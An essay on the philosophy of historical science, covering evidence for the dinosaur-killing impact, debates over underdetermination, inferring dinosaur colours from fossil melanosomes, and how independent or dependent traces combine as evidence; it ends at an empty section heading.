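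*Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (Cleland 2011) gives the fullest version of Cleland's main example, the end-Cretaceous extinction, which destroyed an estimated 75 to 85% of species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. Before 1980, palaeontologists took many explanations seriously, including disease, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanoes and a meteorite. Most suspected that nobody would ever know the cause.

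A thin layer of clay between two layers of limestone marks the extinction worldwide. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that meteoritic dust brings to Earth at a known, constant rate. They expected to find very little, but the clay contained about 10 parts per billion, compared with a background level of about 0.3. Later teams found 1,000 times the background level at some sites in North America.

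Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core when the planet formed. Many asteroids and comets still contain theirs, so a large impact could explain the excess. Volcanoes could also explain it, because they bring up material from the mantle, and at roughly the same time eruptions in the Deccan region of India spread lava over at least a million square kilometres. None of the other hypotheses explained the iridium, so it was a smoking gun that favoured the impact and volcanic hypotheses over the rest.

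A second discovery helped distinguish between those two explanations. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and his colleagues reported quartz grains from the clay with crossing sets of parallel fractures, which only enormous pressure can produce. At the time, geologists knew of such grains only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Some suggested that violent eruptions could produce them too, but fieldwork did not support this. The iridium and the quartz together persuaded most geologists that a meteorite 10 to 15 kilometres wide had struck the Earth. Geologists later found glassy droplets of once-molten rock in the clay, along with soot and ash at tens of thousands of times normal levels.

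The crater was the last piece of evidence to be identified. Surveys of the northern coast of Yucatán, in Mexico, had revealed a circular gravity anomaly at least 170 kilometres across, beneath a kilometre of younger rock. Cleland's papers also give widths of 200 kilometres and 200 to 300 kilometres. She argues that the crater was never pivotal, because a crater alone is evidence of a local disaster, and the evidence of a global one is the iridium and shocked quartz found around the world.

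All of this evidence concerns whether an impact happened, not whether it caused the extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a worldwide iridium layer is 0.5 if there was a large impact and 0.001 if there wasn't. The layer then favours "an impact killed the dinosaurs" over "disease killed them and nothing hit the Earth" by 500 to 1. But it doesn't favour the first hypothesis over "an impact happened, but disease killed the dinosaurs", because the layer has a probability of 0.5 under both. Palaeontologists who accepted the impact but still doubted that it had killed the dinosaurs therefore held a reasonable position.

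They wanted evidence about the timing of the extinctions. The fossil record available in the early 1980s could not show whether the extinctions happened within a few years of one another or over 10,000 to 500,000 years, and some of it suggested that the decline had begun before the impact. The palaeontologist Peter Ward studied ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid with a much richer fossil record than the dinosaurs. In the sea cliffs of northern Spain, the last ammonite he could find lay 10 metres below the clay, and he concluded that they had died out thousands of years too early for the impact to have killed them. He eventually moved a short distance up the coast into France, after trouble with soldiers and local people, and found plenty of ammonites right up to the boundary. Ammonites had apparently suffered a local crisis in Spain but continued to thrive a few miles away.

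Other researchers found an equally abrupt change in plants. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant up to the lower edge of the clay, then disappears, and fern spores replace it. Ferns are among the first plants to colonise devastated ground, as botanists saw after the eruption of Mount St Helens. A disease of dinosaurs is unlikely to have killed ammonites and flowering plants at the same time, so these finds counted against disease as the cause of the extinction, which the iridium could not do.

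They are less effective against the volcanoes, which were also capable of global damage, and geologists still argue about how much the Deccan eruptions contributed. In 2020 a team led by the palaeontologist Pincelli Hull concluded that the main release of volcanic gas began and ended well before the impact, and that only the impact coincided with the extinction. In 2023 Alexander Cox and Brenhin Keller concluded from a different model that gases from the eruptions could have been enough to trigger the extinction. The claim that a large meteorite struck is about as secure as any about the deep past. The leading view is that the impact was the main cause of the extinction, but this is less secure, and the claim that it was the only cause is even less so.

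### Turner's objection

The case shows that historical scientists can succeed. Cleland's more general claim is that the asymmetry of overdetermination makes the probability of finding telling traces "fairly high". Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, denies that this follows. His argument is easiest to assess one premise at a time:

1. Lewis's thesis is about which present facts are sufficient, given the laws of nature, for a past event to have happened.
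2. Facts can be sufficient in this sense even if nobody knows about them or understands the laws that connect them to the event.
3. To infer the event, an investigator has to find some of those facts and know enough to interpret them.
4. So a past event can be overdetermined by present facts while investigators remain unable to tell which of two hypotheses about it is true.

In Turner's example, somebody cleans up after a window breaks but misses a few shards of glass under a refrigerator. Those shards may be sufficient for the breaking of the window, in Lewis's sense, but nobody can use them unless the refrigerator is moved. Even then, whoever finds them might not be able to tell a piece of window from a piece of a jar, let alone work out whether a baseball or a bird broke the window.

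Turner's argument seems to me sound, or at least hard to resist for anyone who accepts what Cleland concedes. She grants his second premise when she writes that some traces may be too small, too scattered or too complicated for any human being to decode, and that Lewis's thesis requires only that they exist. The thesis might still explain why historical scientists search as they do, but it gives no estimate of how often they will succeed.

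Cleland replied in 2011 that Turner underestimates scientists. She argues that natural processes degrade information about the past much more often than they destroy it, and that new instruments keep recovering what seemed lost. Geologists can detect craters under a kilometre of rock, and palaeontologists identified one *Tyrannosaurus* as female because its leg bone contained a layer like the one female birds build up while laying eggs. Cleland also cites dinosaur colours, an unlucky example for Turner. She concludes that historical scientists can never rule out finding a smoking gun. That may be true, but a discovery that can't be ruled out can still be very unlikely. Her examples are also all successes, so they don't show how many traces remain unreadable.

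Fox asked a more basic question in the title of a 2023 chapter, *Does the Present Overdetermine the Past?* There is reason to doubt that it does if "sufficient" is meant strictly, because a handful of shards could have come from another window, or a prankster could have scattered them. Cleland, following Lewis, answers that a prankster would usually leave traces of the prank. But those traces would be somewhere else, so the handful of shards isn't sufficient by itself.

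Cleland allows for this by suggesting that small sets of traces may only make an event highly probable. This version is more believable, but it gives her argument less support. Elga (2001) describes the asymmetry as a contingent feature of the world, and on the weaker version its strength presumably varies from one kind of event to another. An eruption leaves ash over thousands of square kilometres, while a conversation may leave no usable trace. Geologists would have to find out how good the traces of a particular kind of event are, because they can't infer this from the general thesis.

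### Common causes

Cleland also uses the asymmetry to defend the principle of the common cause, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made famous. In her version, when several traces occur together and the combination seems improbable, they probably share a cause. Excess iridium and shocked quartz in the same thin layer all over the world would be a remarkable coincidence if they were unrelated, but a meteorite impact explains both. She adds that the useful explanation is the most recent cause the traces share, since the big bang is a cause of everything.

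In Sober's best-known counterexample, bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for two centuries, for separate reasons. He thinks scientists should favour neither a common cause nor separate causes until they know something about the case. Cleland replies that two rising quantities are not an improbable coincidence, because many things rise over time. If bread prices and sea levels rose in exact proportion, scientists would look for a link, such as a warming climate that melted glaciers and ruined wheat.

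Cleland is right about the bread, but her general defence has a gap. The asymmetry implies that a single event usually has many effects. It doesn't follow that most puzzling coincidences are effects of a single event, since that also depends on how many coincidences arise in other ways. Similarly, the probability of cracks given a campfire differs from the probability of a campfire given cracks. Cleland says that even roughly estimating the second kind of probability is beyond the scope of her paper.

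The preference for common causes does little harm if scientists are ready to give it up. Palaeontologists first treated the extinctions at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, as one long event and looked for one cause. Better dating and more fossils then revealed two extinctions, which Cleland puts about 10 million years apart. Researchers proposed separate causes for each, but also considered whether something earlier, such as the formation of the supercontinent Pangaea, had led to both.

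### Prediction

Cleland also argues that historical scientists, unlike experimenters, mostly don't rely on predictions. The Alvarezes found the iridium while trying to measure something else. Even now, she argues, nobody could deduce an iridium layer from an ancient impact, because the meteorite might have contained little iridium or geological processes might have dispersed it. Ward did say he was testing a prediction, but she considers it only a vague forecast that rocks somewhere would contain ammonites just below the clay and none above it. In her view, the French ammonites would have mattered just as much if he had found them by accident.

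Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, thinks Cleland has defined prediction too narrowly. He suggests a looser sense, in which a hypothesis predicts, relative to a rival, whatever favours it over that rival under the law of likelihood. The impact hypothesis then predicts iridium relative to the pandemic hypothesis, even though neither guarantees it. He also points out that Cleland conflates two incompatible claims. One is that scientists can't derive an iridium layer from an impact, so there is no prediction. The other is that they can, but the layer may since have been dispersed, so failing to find it would count little against an impact.

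Turner defines "prediction" so that every trace favouring a hypothesis counts as a successful one, even if everyone already knew about the trace. His argument therefore succeeds partly by changing the meaning of the word. His better argument is that a vague forecast can still be novel. Nobody could have tailored the impact hypothesis to fit ammonites that Ward had not yet found. Cleland is right that the likelihoods would have been the same if Ward had found them before anyone proposed the hypothesis, but then we would need some other assurance that nobody had adjusted it to fit.

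Some predictions about the past are also quite precise. In a case Cleland herself reports, Robert Dicke's group at Princeton worked out in the 1960s that if the universe began with a big bang, faint microwave radiation should come from every direction, at a few degrees above absolute zero. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson then detected radiation at about 3 degrees.

Failed predictions are harder to interpret. Some geologists reasoned that if ice once covered the whole planet, as the "snowball Earth" hypothesis holds, weathering would have stopped and no sediment would have formed for a long time. Researchers in Oman instead found glacial debris interspersed with layers of sediment. Turner cited this as a rare case in which a failed prediction refuted a historical hypothesis. Cleland answers that it did not, since some geologists had always thought the freeze was incomplete, and the debate continued.

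Historians of the human past make predictions too. Černín (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing and Knowledge of the Human Past*, retells how the philosopher Murray Murphey and others investigated a Wyoming doctor who appeared in records as both Hart and O'Hart. They suspected that his father was James O'Hart, but it might have been Patrick. Nebraska issued no birth certificates until 1904, but if the family was Catholic, there should have been a baptismal record at the nearest Catholic church, which in 1890 was in Plattsmouth. They found a certificate there from June 1890 that named James as the father. They had predicted that a particular document would be in a particular building, which was much less vague than Ward's prediction.

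Černín distinguishes this search for new evidence from tests that extract more information from a trace researchers already have. At Lány, in the Czech Republic, for example, archaeologists found a bone with runes on it in an early Slavic settlement. Historians had thought that the Slavs there had no direct contact with Germanic peoples, who used runes. Radiocarbon dating helped the archaeologists place the bone between 585 and 640. This date supports some kind of contact, which might have been trade, plunder or Germanic people living among the Slavs. Černín also includes physical experiments among these tests, such as those that led the archaeologist Peter Reynolds to doubt that certain Romano-British structures were grain driers.

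The last kind of test Černín describes is the weakest. The classicist David Sider read a fragment of the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as an allusion to a poem by Simonides about the Spartan dead at Thermopylae. His reading makes good sense of Heraclitus's ethics, but Heraclitus may have died before the poem existed. Černín doubts that a coherent interpretation is enough to establish the allusion, and he can think of no archive where Sider could look for more evidence.

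### Whether historical science is weaker

Much of the difference between historical and experimental science is one of degree. Astronomers test a general law about Cepheid variables, stars whose brightness rises and falls, by finding more of them, although they can't alter any of them. Turner adds that plenty of historical research involves no smoking gun. Palaeontologists have noticed that animals in the fossil record tend to be smaller just after mass extinctions, a pattern that no single fossil could establish. Other researchers build models of ancient climates, which can mislead. Cleland reports that early simulations of a snowball Earth left out the carbon dioxide from volcanoes and so indicated that the planet could never thaw.

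Historical science still differs from experimental science in that nobody can intervene in the past. Turner contrasts past events with the tiny things physicists study. Both are unobservable, but physicists can manipulate particles in an accelerator, while geologists can't change anything that happened in the Cretaceous. An experimenter who suspects that something interfered with her result can often remove it and try again. Ward couldn't remove the local crisis from the Spanish coast, so he had to find another coast with the right rocks, and he was lucky that there was one nearby.

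This is a disadvantage, but it doesn't support Gee. A hypothesis can be tested if it makes some observations more probable than its rivals do, and those probabilities don't depend on whether someone produced the observation in a laboratory or dug it up. Historical scientists can't produce more evidence about the same event when the existing evidence runs out. Neither could the Viking scientists once their landers had finished, even though they were doing experiments. How much this matters depends on what has survived. The end-Cretaceous clay is found around the world, but good continuous exposures of rock from the end of the Permian are scarce, and geologists who want to know whether an impact also caused that extinction can't make more.

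## When several explanations fit the same trace

Geologists with only a few exposures of end-Permian rock may find that two explanations fit the evidence equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which explanation to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a friend who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. You can rule out six oranges, but you can't tell whether she bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

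A look in her bag would settle it, unless she has already eaten the fruit. Turner calls two hypotheses weakly empirically equivalent if all the evidence available today supports them equally well, and strongly empirically equivalent if all the evidence that will ever be available would do so. Anyone can check today's evidence, but claiming strong equivalence also means predicting what people will find and learn to measure.

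The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that forecasts that rival hypotheses will stay tied are never final. New instruments extend what people can observe, and scientists revise the auxiliary assumptions that connect hypotheses with observations. Laudan and Leplin accept that there may be good reasons to think a particular tie will last, but they want those reasons given for each case.

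### Turner's four conditions

Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, restates the conditions he had set out ten years earlier for what he calls local underdetermination:

1. The two hypotheses are incompatible and are genuine rivals.
2. All the evidence available now supports them equally well.
3. As far as anyone can tell, they are about equally good in other respects, such as simplicity and explanatory power.
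4. Background theories give us some reason to think that future evidence won't favour either of them.

Without the condition about future evidence, every question that a laboratory expects to answer next week would count. When all four conditions hold, Turner advises suspending judgement about which hypothesis is true, but other hypotheses can still be rejected. For example, you can be sure that your friend didn't buy six oranges while having no opinion about whether she bought one or two.

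The usual reason to expect a tie to last is that an information-destroying process, one that leads from many different starting points to the same end state, came between the event and the present. Sober's example is a ball released from the rim of a bowl. The ball was certain to come to rest at the bottom whether someone released it from the north side or the south side, so its final position doesn't favor either starting point. The likelihood ratio is 1, and measuring the position more precisely won't change that.

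Information can also fade gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each unit of time a wingless lineage has a 1% chance of gaining wings and a winged one has a 1% chance of losing them. After 10 units, finding wings favours a winged ancestor over a wingless one by about 10 to 1. After 100 units the ratio is 1.3 to 1, and after 300 it is only 1.005 to 1. Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel showed in 2014 that information about the starting state decays exponentially if a process's next state depends only on its present one and, after enough steps, any state could have led to any other. As Turner points out, only evidence can show which evolutionary processes meet these conditions.

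In both examples, some trace of the start may remain. The ball may have left a line in the dust on the side of the bowl, which would favour one starting point over another even though the ball's position doesn't. So an argument that two hypotheses will stay equally well supported has to cover every effect that could distinguish them, and people can easily overlook some.

During fossilisation, soft tissue usually rots before sediment can protect it, so a fat animal and a lean one can leave the same skeleton. In the book *All Yesterdays* (2013), John Conway, C. M. Kosemen and Darren Naish painted a chubby *Parasaurolophus*, a plant-eating dinosaur, that fits the bones as well as the usual lean reconstructions do. They also drew a cow the way artists usually draw dinosaurs, and it came out bizarrely streamlined.

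Gaps in sediment cause a different problem. Suppose a layer 60 million years old lies directly on one 80 million years old in a cliff. Sediment may never have settled there in between, or it may have built up before a river carried it away. In either case, a species that died out early in the gap and one that died out near its end both disappear from the cliff at the same line. A geologist may be able to find another cliff where sediment kept accumulating, much as Ward found his ammonites by moving along the coast. If erosion removed those layers across the whole region, there may be no such cliff.

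### A plant and some footprints

*Caytonia* is an extinct seed plant from the age of the dinosaurs. Palaeobotanists have its leaves, its pollen organs and its seed capsules, but nobody has found a whole plant, so they can't say whether it was a shrub, a vine or a tree.

The first question is whether *Caytonia* was a shrub or a tree. Either could have grown the same leaves and seeds, and neither hypothesis is noticeably simpler. There is also some reason to expect the tie to last, because wind and water carry shed leaves and seeds away from the stem before sediment buries them. The four conditions seem to hold, so a botanist should suspend judgement about how tall *Caytonia* grew.

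The shrub and vine hypotheses may be compatible, since *Caytonia* could have grown as a shrub in the open and as a vine where it had something to climb, as poison ivy does. The reason for expecting the tie between shrub and tree to last isn't very strong either, since a single slab with the leaves still attached to a thick trunk would break it. Less direct evidence might also help, because, as Laudan and Leplin point out, a hypothesis can gain support from its connections with other well-supported claims. If botanists learned that all the plant's close relatives were trees, they would have some reason to think it was a tree too, even if they found no more fossils of it.

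Footprints raise similar problems. The shape of a print depends on the sole of the foot, how the animal moved and how firm the mud was. Two species with similar feet can therefore leave the same print, and the tracks hardly ever lead to a skeleton that would distinguish them. Palaeontologists may be justified in matching a print to a broad group of animals, but usually not in naming a species.

An animal's behaviour can be harder to infer from its tracks than the kind of animal it was. Tracks by the Paluxy River in Texas include a "chase sequence" left by a group of sauropods, the huge long-necked plant-eaters, and at least one theropod, a dinosaur of the mostly meat-eating group that includes *Tyrannosaurus*. The theropod may have been hunting, as the name implies, or it may have walked the same way some hours later, while the mud was still soft. If its trail turns wherever a sauropod's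 trail turns, that favours hunting, but much less so if the shoreline forced every passing animal to turn there. Someone who looked only at separate prints could think the evidence supported both hypotheses equally when the full trackway would favour one of them.

### A world five minutes old

These problems are local because they concern particular hypotheses about one plant or one set of tracks. Global underdetermination affects every claim about the past. In 1921 the philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out that it is logically possible that the world sprang into existence five minutes ago, with a population that "remembered" an unreal past. If we add that it appeared with exactly the fossils, documents and memories that a long history would have left, every observation is as probable on this hypothesis as on the ordinary one, so no observation can favour either.

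Russell called the hypothesis "logically tenable but uninteresting", and many philosophers agree. Kyle Stanford, whose distinction between local and global problems Turner adopted, compares such hypotheses to Descartes's imagined evil demon, which deceived him about everything. They cast doubt on every belief, including the belief that you had breakfast, so they are not a special problem for palaeontology. Palaeontologists also can't investigate them, since no possible discovery would bear on them.

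The five-minute hypothesis depends on the ordinary one in another way, because its defender has to work out what a long history would have left behind to say which fossils the world appeared with. There is also no more reason to choose five minutes than six minutes or a week.

Traces cannot refute Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with apparent records of a longer past. Philosophers who set it aside assume that a belief can be reasonable even if the evidence doesn't exclude every alternative, and that a world full of coordinated but misleading traces is much less credible to begin with. A Bayesian can express the second assumption as a very low prior. A likelihoodist who refuses to use priors can say only that the evidence favours neither Russell's hypothesis nor a long past, and needs some other reason to set Russell's aside. One possible reason is simplicity,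 because a single long history explains why the traces agree, but this assumes that simplicity is a guide to truth.

Currie thinks Russell was a little too quick to call the five-minute hypothesis uninteresting, because it shows that what we can know about the past depends partly on what the past was like. That applies to local problems too. The assumptions that let us ignore the five-minute world don't settle whether *Caytonia* was a shrub or a tree, because both exist and a fossil plant could plausibly have been either.

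### The colours of the dinosaurs

Turner first predicted in 2005 that we would probably never know the colours of the dinosaurs, and he gave them as an example of local underdetermination.

At about the same time, Jakob Vinther, a graduate student at Yale, was trying to find out why squid ink fossilises. Lius writes in *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* that Vinther saw under the microscope a mass of dark balls a few hundred nanometres across, virtually identical in fresh ink and in ink hundreds of millions of years old. He suspected they were melanosomes, the tiny structures in cells that contain the pigment melanin. In the feathers of living birds, melanosomes with mostly black pigment tend to be shaped like sausages, and those with mostly reddish pigment like meatballs. If fossil feathers contained melanosomes too, their shapes might indicate the feathers' colour.

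Vinther's supervisor, Derek Briggs, was sceptical at first but suggested a test. They examined a bird feather about 100 million years old with visible black and white bands. If the bodies preserved in it were melanosomes, they should appear only in the black bands, and they did. The result, published in 2008, counted against the older view that such bodies were fossil bacteria, since there was no obvious reason for bacteria feeding on a dead feather to avoid the white parts.

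Two dinosaur studies followed in 2010, within a week of each other. A group that included Mike Benton of the University of Bristol looked at *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered theropod from China, and found only the reddish type of melanosome in filaments from its tail. They inferred that the tail's dark stripes had been chestnut to reddish brown. Vinther's group sampled 29 feathers of another small dinosaur, *Anchiornis*, and compared the melanosomes statistically with those of living birds. They reconstructed the animal with a mostly grey body, a reddish-brown crest, and long white limb feathers with black tips.

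A dispute over *Archaeopteryx*, the early bird, soon showed that the method could mislead. In 2012 one team studied its melanosomes and reported that it had black wing feathers. The following year another team used X-rays to map the chemical remains of the pigment across a whole feather, and concluded that the feathers were lighter, with black edges and tips. As Turner explains, melanosomes show the colour only at the point sampled.

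The palaeontologist Mary Schweitzer doubted that the bodies were melanosomes. She and her colleagues argued that bacteria on feathers can have the same size, shape and arrangement, and that Vinther needed chemical tests. Vinther replied that the bodies appeared only where an animal has pigment, whereas bacteria "should be" all over it. He also compared melanosomes from hundreds of animals with the bacteria in Schweitzer's study and found that the bacteria were much larger. The argument from location seems better, because it doesn't depend on which bacteria someone chooses to compare.

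Even if the bodies are melanosomes, they may have changed shape during fossilisation, which matters because the method infers colour from shape. Maria McNamara, then at Yale, put feathers under high temperature and pressure to imitate fossilisation, and the melanosomes survived but changed shape. Vinther later ran a similar experiment and found that some became unrecognisable. He suggested that such experiments may not reproduce what happens in the ground, but even if he is right, natural fossilisation isn't necessarily gentler. Benton thinks that melanosomes mostly lose water and shrink a little. If they shrink evenly, sausage-shaped melanosomes stay sausage-shaped, but if some shrink more in one direction than another, a black feather could look like a red one.

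In a 2019 study, Vinther and his colleagues reported that their method of inferring colour from shape was right 62% of the time in birds whose colour anyone can check. McNamara contrasts this with the 95% confidence that scientists usually require, but the two figures measure different things. A method that is right 62% of the time can still provide useful evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five possible colours, the method identifies each correctly 62% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four. The answer "black" then has a probability of 0.62 if the feather was black and 0.095 if it was brown, so it favours black over brown by about 6.5 to 1.

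The method mistakes some colours more often than others, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. According to Vinther, it predicts black and reddish brown well but has trouble distinguishing grey from some blues, because both come from long, wide melanosomes. A fossil could therefore be good evidence that a feather was grey rather than reddish brown, but almost no evidence that it was grey rather than blue.

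The dispute has narrowed but continues. Schweitzer no longer objects to the idea that melanosomes can persist, but she and McNamara still deny that anyone can infer a dinosaur's colours from melanosome shape alone. Vinther agrees that the method needs improving but not that it fails. Benton hopes for chemical analyses that everyone will trust. Feathers may also have contained other pigments, which melanosomes would not reveal. The evidence that some feathers had dark and light markings is strong, and the reddish-brown tail of *Sinosauropteryx* is a reasonable inference, but the grey of *Anchiornis* is less certain.

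Palaeontologists know much less about the colour of dinosaurs without feathers. Fossil skin is rare, and one group of researchers doubts that the melanosomes in reptile skin vary enough for anyone to infer colour from them.

### What Turner got wrong

Turner admits that he lost his bet "in dramatic fashion", but he doesn't think he was wrong to call the colours a case of local underdetermination. Scientists had known about fossil feathers since 1861, and before Vinther nobody had thought of looking in them for clues to colour. At the time, the evidence didn't favour one hypothesis about the colours over another, and background theories gave some reason to expect that to last, but those theories then changed.

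He says his mistake was using the example to support a general pessimism about historical science. He thinks optimists make the opposite mistake if they treat Vinther's success as a sign that most lost information will turn up. Each success also tends to raise more detailed questions. For example, nobody knows whether *Sinosauropteryx* hatchlings were the same colour as adults. Dinosaurs also probably had four types of colour receptor, as birds do, while humans have three. They may have seen ultraviolet markings on one another that no reconstruction shows.

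This seems right about the general lesson, but Turner is rather lenient about his own prediction. "Some reason" to think that evidence won't turn up is a low standard, and meeting it doesn't make it probable that we will never know. In 2005 he had good grounds for suspending judgement about whether a given dinosaur was brown, but he needed much stronger grounds to predict that scientists would never find out.

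Turner considers whether philosophers should stop making such forecasts. He distinguishes a bet that nobody will answer a question with current methods from a bet that nobody will answer it with any future method. A bet that nobody would infer dinosaur colours with the methods of 2005 would have won. Bets against all future methods are riskier, but he thinks some are safe. Scientists will probably never know whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago, or exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid struck.

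The tyrannosaur example has held up, although researchers can now roughly estimate the population. In 2021 a team led by the palaeontologist Charles Marshall estimated that about 20,000 *Tyrannosaurus rex* were alive at any one time, with a plausible range from 1,300 to 328,000. That is more than many people would have expected anyone to learn, but still very far from an exact number on a particular day.

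Scientists also have to make these bets to decide what to work on, and Turner notices a danger in this. If everyone agrees that a question is hopeless, nobody develops the method that would answer it, and the hypotheses stay tied because everyone predicted they would. Suspending judgement about the answer therefore shouldn't automatically mean abandoning the question, although limited money and time force scientists to abandon some questions.

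### Scarce data and old data

Currie (2021) argues in *Stepping forwards by looking back* that underdetermination is a bad way to frame the difficulties of historical science. The debate has concentrated on how much information geological time destroys. Following Leonelli, Currie separates the time in which past events happened from the time in which people produce, store and reuse data about them. Evidence can disappear or return during the second period even if nothing changes in the ground.

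*The Swamp Zombie's Journey* (Currie, 2016) describes a good example, the Paluxy tracks. In 1940 the fossil collector Roland T. Bird photographed the chase sequence, then removed it in three sections. One went to New York, another went to a museum in Texas and has deteriorated badly, and the third has disappeared. *Historical Photogrammetry* (Falkingham, Bates and Farlow, 2014) reconstructs the site digitally from 17 of Bird's photographs. Photogrammetry works out the three-dimensional shape of a surface from pictures taken at different angles. Researchers can check the reconstruction against the surviving slabs.

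Currie calls such material legacy data, meaning data produced with different technology and practices from those of the scientists who now use them. Bird could not have had this use in mind. His photographs let scientists examine how the trails run through a section that no longer exists, though they don't prove that the theropod was hunting.

Old data can also be too poor to decide between two hypotheses. At Laetoli in Tanzania, researchers in the 1970s found a trail that might have belonged to an early relative of humans or to a bear walking upright. *Footprint evidence of early hominin locomotor diversity at Laetoli, Tanzania* (2021) describes an attempt to model the prints from photographs taken in 1977. There were only four photographs, all taken at oblique angles, and the team left one out because its exposure was so different. A string lay across one of the prints, deep shadows obscured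 others, and nobody could find the casts. Luckily, the original prints had survived. The team excavated them again in 2019, compared them with the prints of bears, chimpanzees and humans, and concluded that a human relative had made them.

People also shape fossils before anyone measures them. *Overcoming the underdetermination of specimens* describes how preparators chisel away whatever they judge to be rock, which is often the same colour and texture as the fossil. They can't undo this, and another preparator might have produced a different shape. Later reuse can hide how little of the fossil was found. The enormous dinosaur *Argentinosaurus* left only a few vertebrae, scraps of rib and a lower leg bone. A museum built a complete skeleton from these and the general anatomy of similar animals, and in 2013 researchers digitised that skeleton to simulate how the animal walked. Viewers of the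 simulation could easily forget that most of the animal is reconstructed.

The dinosaur colours fit Currie's account well, since Briggs himself was among those who had earlier described similar bodies in fossil feathers as bacteria. Wylie (2016) finds in *Shadow Data* that archaeologists who reuse old data often end up questioning the assumptions behind its original collection, and something similar happened here.

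*Caytonia* fits less well. A museum drawer may contain an unrecognised stem with the right leaves, but if none has survived, better curation won't find one. The ball at the bottom of the bowl doesn't fit at all. Turner's conditions are also compatible with Currie's point, because they refer to the evidence and background theories available at a given time, and both can change.

Underdetermination still seems an accurate name for the tie between two hypotheses. But Currie is right that it explains the tie poorly, because the term applies equally whether the event left no usable trace, a museum lost the trace, or nobody yet knows how to interpret it. He proposes that philosophers spend less effort predicting whether scientists will succeed and more effort studying how they make the most of scarce evidence. For the missing Paluxy slab, that meant looking through old photographs, while for *Caytonia*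 it probably means more digging.

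## How several traces combine

An inconclusive trace can still be useful. Several weak traces together can favour a hypothesis much more strongly than any one of them does, as long as they are independent of one another given each hypothesis being compared.

Suppose archaeologists find cracked stones, charcoal and a patch of baked soil on a hillside. Each trace has a probability of 0.6 if people lit a campfire there and 0.2 if a wildfire passed through (the numbers are invented), so each favours the campfire by 3 to 1. If the traces are independent given each hypothesis, the probability of finding all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, after a campfire and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, after a wildfire. Together they favour the campfire by 27 to 1, which is 3 × 3 × 3. Someone who initially gave each hypothesis a probability of 50% would raise the campfire's to 75% after one trace and 96% after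 all three.

Two traces are independent given a hypothesis if, supposing that the hypothesis is true, finding one doesn't change the probability of finding the other:

P(E1 and E2|H) = P(E1|H) × P(E2|H)

The likelihood ratios of several traces multiply if, under each hypothesis, finding one trace doesn't change how likely the others are. The traces can still be linked before we suppose either hypothesis. Someone who doesn't know whether there was a fire on a hillside should expect baked soil more after finding charcoal, because the charcoal makes a fire more likely. But if the traces are still linked after we suppose that either hypothesis is true, multiplying the ratios can give the wrong result.

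In the extreme case, any fire that cracked the stones was certain to leave charcoal and baked soil too. The probability of all three traces is then the probability of the cracked stones, 0.6 after a campfire and 0.2 after a wildfire, so together they favour the campfire by only 3 to 1. Most real cases lie between this extreme and full independence. In general, we ask how probable the second trace is under each hypothesis, given the first. If baked soil has a probability of 0.8 after a campfire that cracked stones and 0.6 after a wildfire that did, it contributes a factor of 1.33 instead of 3.

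Dependence between traces can even reverse the direction of the evidence. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% for the other suspects. Each clue favours La Jolla by 1.5 to 1, so multiplying gives 2.25 to 1. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together favour the other suspects by 2 to 1. The example is contrived, as Stegenga and Menon admit, but it shows that results from unrelated methods, such as a hair comparison and a blood test, aren't necessarily independent in the sense the multiplication rule requires.

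### Hidden dependence

In practice, the more common problem is that all the traces have gone through the same doubtful step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists thought they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria, which they called the mesosome. They saw it with electron microscopes and light microscopes, and biochemists purified it and tested what it did. Most biologists now think mesosomes were an artefact. Stegenga and Menon explain that the apparently varied evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

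A conclusion may still be true when all the evidence for it shares a possible source of error. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacteria into another, including its chemical composition, tests with enzymes and measurements of how it absorbed ultraviolet light. Critics pointed out that every test used material purified in the same way. That material could have contained up to 5% protein without anyone noticing, and the protein might have been responsible. Avery was right about DNA, but his six results weren't independent, because the same impurity could have affected all of them.

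If several traces share a weakness, it limits their combined likelihood ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three pieces of charcoal from a hearth all give radiocarbon dates of about 5,000 years, and the rival hypothesis is that the hearth is 3,000 years old. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that groundwater soaked the whole site with old carbon, which would make 3,000-year-old charcoal look 5,000 years old. Even if the hearth is 3,000 years old, the probability that all three dates come out at about 5,000 years is at least 0.1. So the dates can't favour the older hearth by more than 10 to 1, and dating another thirty pieces wouldn't raise that limit. A magnetic date for the baked soil might raise it, because old carbon doesn't affect magnetic dating.

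To look for hidden dependence, it helps to suppose that the favoured hypothesis is false and ask how the first trace could still have arisen. If the answer is contamination, a badly calibrated instrument or a collector who kept only certain specimens, the next question is whether it would also have produced the second trace. Some overlap is harmless. Stegenga and Menon doubt that two lines of evidence ever rest on completely separate background theories, and they think a shared theory matters only if it is open to doubt. This is because the ceiling depends on how likely the shared error is. If the chance of contamination were one in a million instead of one in ten, the ceiling would be a million to 1.

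### Agreement on a number

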